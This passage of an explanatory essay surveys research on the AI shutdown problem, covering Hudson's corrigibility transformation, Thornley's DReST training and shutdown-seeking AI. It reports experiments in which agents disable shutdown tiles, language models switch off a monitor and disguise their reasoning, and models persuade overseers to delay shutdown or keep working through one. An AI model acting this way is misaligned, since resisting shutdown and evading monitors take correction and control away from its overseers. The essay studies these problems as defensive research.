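Compensation keeps the agent's goal and adds reward to make up for what the agent loses by stopping. The reward module's programmers could instead change the goal so that the agent loses less by stopping. Researchers have proposed rewarding an agent as if it could refuse to stop, training it to have no preference about how long it runs, and making shutdown its goal.

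### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto (October 2025, revised August 2026), starts by letting the agent refuse updates, which can be new goals or shutdowns. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an official channel while it acts. Refusing carries no penalty and always works.

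An agent that can refuse shutdown without losing anything has no reason to protect itself in any other way. Blocking the button or misleading the programmers would take effort and achieve nothing that refusing doesn't. The agent's resistance is therefore limited to one yes-or-no choice, which is all the designers have to change.

Let Q(a, refuse) be the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a, refused any update, and went on pursuing that goal. Hudson's new reward is

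reward = Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and

reward = Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them,

where δ is a positive bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it has chosen the action, before carrying it out, and its new goal gives no weight to any later reward.

Ignoring later reward removes the agent's usual reason to survive, but is not enough by itself. Q measures long-run success, so an action that disabled the shutdown button could still earn a high score, just earlier. If the agent can refuse shutdown freely, disabling the button is wasted effort. Giving accepting and refusing the same value, that of refusing, then makes the agent indifferent between them, and δ breaks the tie.

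Hudson illustrates this with a grid like Leike and colleagues', where a tile on the way to the target may trigger an order to shut down and a button off the path disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour to the button reduces the reward by 1, the tile triggers the order 90% of the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Hudson's reward |
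|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent goes straight to the target and stops if the tile signals it to. It gets δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a shutdown. Designers therefore don't have to set the reward within a narrow range, as they do with a fixed reward for a press. The agent also has no reason to use its button to make bets. Q is calculated as if the agent refuses every press, so an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails leaves the value of the toss at 5, minus the effort of building the arm.

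Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the new agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would have, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. This would be false if people treated corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects people to be more cooperative with them. The agent also lets people stop an action halfway through. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum version of the proposal, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips stops midway through taking over the world when someone says "please stop".

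The timing of the reward also protects the reward module. If the AI decides to seize the module, it receives its reward for that decision before the seizure takes effect, and later rewards don't count. This holds even for an AI that has come to want reward for its own sake, as long as it wants only the next reward.

Hudson's agent neglects its button, as the indifferent agent does. If ignoring a loose wire gains the agent 0.01 in reward, Q is higher for ignoring it and the bonus is the same either way, so the agent ignores it. Hudson warns that the agent has no reason to avoid ways of preventing updates that don't reduce its reward, so designers should ensure that disrupting the official channel reduces its reward at least slightly.

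For sub-agents, Hudson adds a penalty on any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal. The penalty exceeds the difference in value between the best action and the worst, so no benefit from creating such an agent can outweigh it. The agent can refuse updates on behalf of all the agents it creates, so it loses nothing under Q by making them open to correction. An agent that followed this rule would include the stop feature in its excavators. But the proof assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests approximating the list, for now, with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. A reward module would need a classifier to recognize even these actions.

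### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the reward on a grid with two shutdown tiles, each of which stops the agent 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a matching button. Only one tile is an official channel. The agent should disable the unofficial tile, walk to the target, and stop if the official tile signals it to. The target was worth 32 and δ was 8.

Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, agents with the new reward accepted an official shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% maximum, while agents with the ordinary reward accepted in 6%. Hudson also trained agents that had the ordinary reward but could not refuse shutdown. In 63% of runs, they disabled the official tile before crossing it.

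The comparison with a direct reward for shutdown is less convincing. Some agents could earn 128 for shutting down, four times the value of the target, but only 9% did. An agent that maximized this reward would have kept stepping back onto the tile until it got the order. All the agents had first practiced refusing and then trained for only 1,024 more episodes, so these may not have had time to discover the larger reward.

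In a second test, agents earned 1 for every fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit. Agents with Hudson's reward accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervisor. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 supervised fruits on average, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents, and picked fewer ripe ones.

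Hudson then tried the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it noticed the cheating. When the goal was to pass without getting caught, the models switched off the monitor in 73% of attempts and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17%. Hudson next told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The rates fell to 1% and 0.1%, but the models cheated as often as before.

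The first drop is weak evidence, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. The second is more interesting, because the new prompt still said that disguising their reasoning could help the models avoid detection, though it no longer made avoiding detection part of their goal. But almost all the disguising came from one model, Kimi K2.5, and prompting a model doesn't show what training it on the reward would produce.

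### Whether a planner can be that short-sighted

Parts of Hudson's method suit a reward module. The choice to accept or refuse could be one output line from the learned part of the AI, which hand-written code can read without representing any concepts. Programmers could set the discount factor to zero, so the critic learns to predict only the reward for the current choice. A second critic, which doesn't steer the AI, would estimate Q.

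This second critic would look ahead, which partly answers Byrnes's worry that an AI without preferences about the future would achieve little. It could learn mostly from undisturbed work, because accepting and refusing an update lead to the same results when none arrives. But if programmers stopped only the work that was going badly, the critic would overestimate the rest, as the second critic used for compensation does.

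Keeping the AI itself short-sighted is harder. Hudson argues that neural networks may be short-sighted by default and need a training signal to acquire long-term goals, but admits that nobody can be certain of this. Hudson's reward could be such a signal, because it is high whenever a plan would do well in the long run. An AI that wants immediate approval and an AI that wants to cure cancer would choose much the same research plans and earn much the same reward. If training produces the second AI, it has a reason to survive regardless of the discount factor the programmers chose. Its learned liking for accepting updates would then have to outweigh its wish to finish the work.

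When an AI plans, it is also harder to tell where one choice ends and the next begins. An action in the grid is a single step, but a brain-like AI can adopt a plan that covers a month, and the reward for adopting it depends on how the whole month would go. Programmers could have the module reward only short plans, but they would need a way to tell how much of the future a thought covers.

The AI also has to be able to refuse shutdown, or at least believe that it can. If a hand-written reflex cut the power despite a refusal, the AI would again have a reason to disable the reflex, like the agents in the grid that couldn't refuse. Programmers would have to give the AI the ability to overrule them and trust it never to use that ability.

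### Preferences only between courses of equal length

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants an agent that doesn't care when it stops. In 2024 he proved three theorems about why such agents are hard to design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains the first, which applies to an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent cares about the results but not about whether it has tampered with the button, and it satisfies several standard conditions of rational choice. Such an agent prevents the press if it even slightly prefers what it expects without one, and causes the press if it even slightly prefers what it expects after one.

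The second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. If an agent can rank any two outcomes and is indifferent between stopping now and stopping later, slightly improving either option makes the agent prefer it. According to the third theorem, a patient agent will even accept a loss to influence the button. Compensation is meant to restore indifference every time, so it depends on getting the amount exactly right.

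Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown, and to choose at random when the times differ. This lack of preference is meant to persist when the options change slightly. Similarly, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

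This doesn't mean that the agent chooses at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, it can never be certain when it will stop, so its actions only change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone with no favorite flavor won't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

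In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips has a 90% chance of stopping early if it allows shutdown and a 10% chance if it resists. The agent loses one paperclip by resisting.

| Action | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. For cases where the comparisons conflict, Thornley adds conditions that make the agent combine the scores for different lengths using fixed weights, so it never counts a change in the probability of stopping as a gain. It can still invest for the future, because a later payoff counts in the cases where it keeps running.

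### Training an agent not to care about length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function called DReST to produce these preferences. The agent plays the same small grid many times without being able to remember its earlier runs. It collects coins before a fixed shutdown time, and can delay that time by stepping on a button. Its reward for a coin is

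λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of the run, k is the number of lengths available, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The other factor lowers the reward for repeating a length. If λ is 0.8 and the agent's first two runs were both short, the factor on its third run is 0.8 for another short run and 1.25 for a long one.

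The agent can't remember which length it chose last, so it can't take turns. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in the time it has. The method worked on simple agents that stored their behavior in a table. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and tested them on unseen grids. On a neutrality scale where 1 means an even choice between two lengths, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, while ordinary agents scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice prevents overfitting.

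They then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written choices between short and long runs. On 1,000 new prompts, the DReST model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long one 436 times, while the ordinary model always chose the long one. In a separate test, the models could gain expected reward by influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. The ordinary model did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

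*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the work posted on the forum LessWrong, used two larger models and a harder test. On 500 prompts, the models could choose to make an early shutdown less likely. This choice raised their average score but lowered their score for every length, as in the paperclip example. Training cut the average probability of this choice from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, it was the most likely answer on 59% of prompts before training and on under 1% after.

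The models had trained only on choices with certain results, so this is evidence that what they learned carries over to choices with uncertain results. But Thornley's agent should never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and a Qwen model that does so three times in ten is still far from that standard. Control tests suggest that Qwen had learned roughly the right rule. It chose to influence shutdown when this improved its score for every length, and was nearly indifferent when influence did not affect its score. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length.

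### What the agent still gets wrong

An agent that ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown can be reckless. Thornley imagines one that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises its chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so honest work earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. But the agent compares the options separately for the case where it is shut down early and the case where it isn't. Stealing earns $1 more in each, so the agent steals. A compensated agent accepts bad bets that it won't be shut down for much the same reason. Thornley answers that the stealing agent at least lets people switch it off and retrain it to dislike stealing.

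The agent can also bet on the news. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent is likely to stop early if a coin toss brings good news. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good. With the robot, a larger share of the cases where the agent stops late are profitable, so their average value rises from 2.5 to 3.33. The value of stopping early stays at 2, so the agent builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, because it would lose 1 when it stops early and would also end up with less on average when it stops late. Thornley therefore expects the problem to be small wherever such commitments are expensive.

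Thornley's agent avoids one fault of the algorithms that drank the whisky. Only a shutdown signal ends a course of events, so being hit by a car doesn't change how long the course of events lasts. If a robot will be shut down at a known time whatever it does, it waits for traffic to clear, because it would get less useful work done before then if it were damaged.

Hudson objects that the method treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose people announce that they will switch the agent off tonight, leaving a one-in-a-million chance that it will still be running tomorrow. It can make its equipment safe, which is worth 1 whether or not it survives, or start a job worth 3 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. If shutting down tonight and running until tomorrow get equal weight, safety scores 2 and the job scores 3, so the agent starts the job. Designers could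 give tomorrow a smaller weight, but because the weights are fixed, the smaller weight would also apply on ordinary days, when the agent ought to care about tomorrow.

The proposal also doesn't make the agent look after its button or its sub-agents. It may build a factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one of the researchers agreed that the preferences alone guarantee nothing about sub-agents. The easiest agents for it to create would be copies of itself, which would share its neutrality, and it wouldn't give up anything to create other agents secretly. Neither of these facts gives it a reason to spend 0.01 on a stop feature for its excavators.

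Part of DReST would be easy to write into a reward module, because the module can measure the length of a run with a clock and the wire from the button. The estimate m could come from the critic, and a rough one is enough. But the AI has to repeat the same situation without remembering earlier runs, while keeping what it learned from them about how to choose. A brain-like AI forms memories and learns how to choose in the same continuing process, so if programmers restored an old copy between runs, they would also erase what it had learned about choosing.

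Byrnes's critic also gives each plan a single number, which can't represent a lack of preference that survives small improvements. Programmers would need a critic that makes a separate estimate for each possible shutdown time and combines the estimates with fixed weights. This would require changing the learning machinery as well as the reward.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes giving the AI a much simpler final goal, which is only to be shut down. People shut it down after it has done useful work. *Towards shutdownable agents* credits a similar suggestion to Martin, Everitt and Hutter in 2016. A reward module could issue the reward when it detected a press of the shutdown button, without estimating what continuing would have been worth.

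This AI would have no reason to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and little use for money or power once it was off. But the AI in Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* wants its button pressed repeatedly, so it has a reason to guard the button indefinitely.

But a shutdown-seeking AI might misbehave to get itself shut down, as Soares and colleagues warned that an agent would if it were rewarded too much for shutdown. If immediate shutdown is worth 1 to the AI and each day of delay reduces that value by 10%, shutdown at the end of an honest ten-day job is worth about 0.35 today. The AI would get the full value of 1 by committing a theft that alarms the programmers into pressing the button at once.

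Goldstein and Robinson reply that this behavior would work as a tripwire. An AI with another goal might hide a dangerous ability until nobody could stop it, but an AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to reveal the ability early, and people can then switch it off and learn from what happened. The reply is persuasive when a minor offense is enough to make the programmers press the button. It is weaker if they are slow to react, because the AI then has to do something worse, and it fails if the first alarming act is irreversible.

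Programmers could try two buttons, a rewarded one for finished work and an unrewarded one for emergencies. If the AI misbehaved, they would press the emergency button and it would get no reward. But the AI would have a reason to prevent that press, because it would lose the reward it was working toward. Removing that reason would require compensating the AI for emergency presses, which would bring back the original shutdown problem.

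A brain-like AI would also have to be taught about the reward, so its critic would need to experience several rewarded shutdowns, with a restart after each. The AI might then expect a restart every time and look forward to a long series of shutdowns, which would give it a reason to secure its future after all. It also gains nothing from what happens after a press, so it has no reason to stop the excavators before it shuts down.

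### Whether the problem calls for such remedies

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that researchers have accepted remedies that have serious drawbacks, without enough evidence that they need them. He considers only cases in which an AI's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. He requires the AI to stop when asked and not try to prevent the request, but he allows it to cause its own shutdown. A shutdown-seeking AI could meet both conditions and still fail his third, which is to pursue its other goals competently.

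Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the information a shutdown request gives the agent. Suppose an AI expects its work to be worth 10, with a 1% chance of a disaster worth −100. Continuing is then worth 8.9 on average. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 20%, continuing is worth −12, so it should stop. An AI that respects people's wishes may also dislike disobeying a request, even if it would otherwise prefer to carry on. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

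The experimental evidence of resistance is also limited. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen language models kept working through an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down.

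Thorstad uses Thornley's proposal to illustrate the drawback of a remedy. In one grid, an agent can collect a second coin only by pressing the button that gives it three more steps. A DReST agent presses the button only half the time, however valuable the second coin is. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in real use, where the agent is never certain how long it will run, but nobody has tested this yet.

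Thorstad's argument works for an AI that already counts a human disaster as a loss or wants to obey. Language models learn a good deal about both from human text. A brain-like AI's critic would have to learn these values from rewards, and if those rewards depended only on outward behavior, the AI might learn only to look obedient. It would then treat a request to stop mainly as a sign that people were about to interrupt its work.
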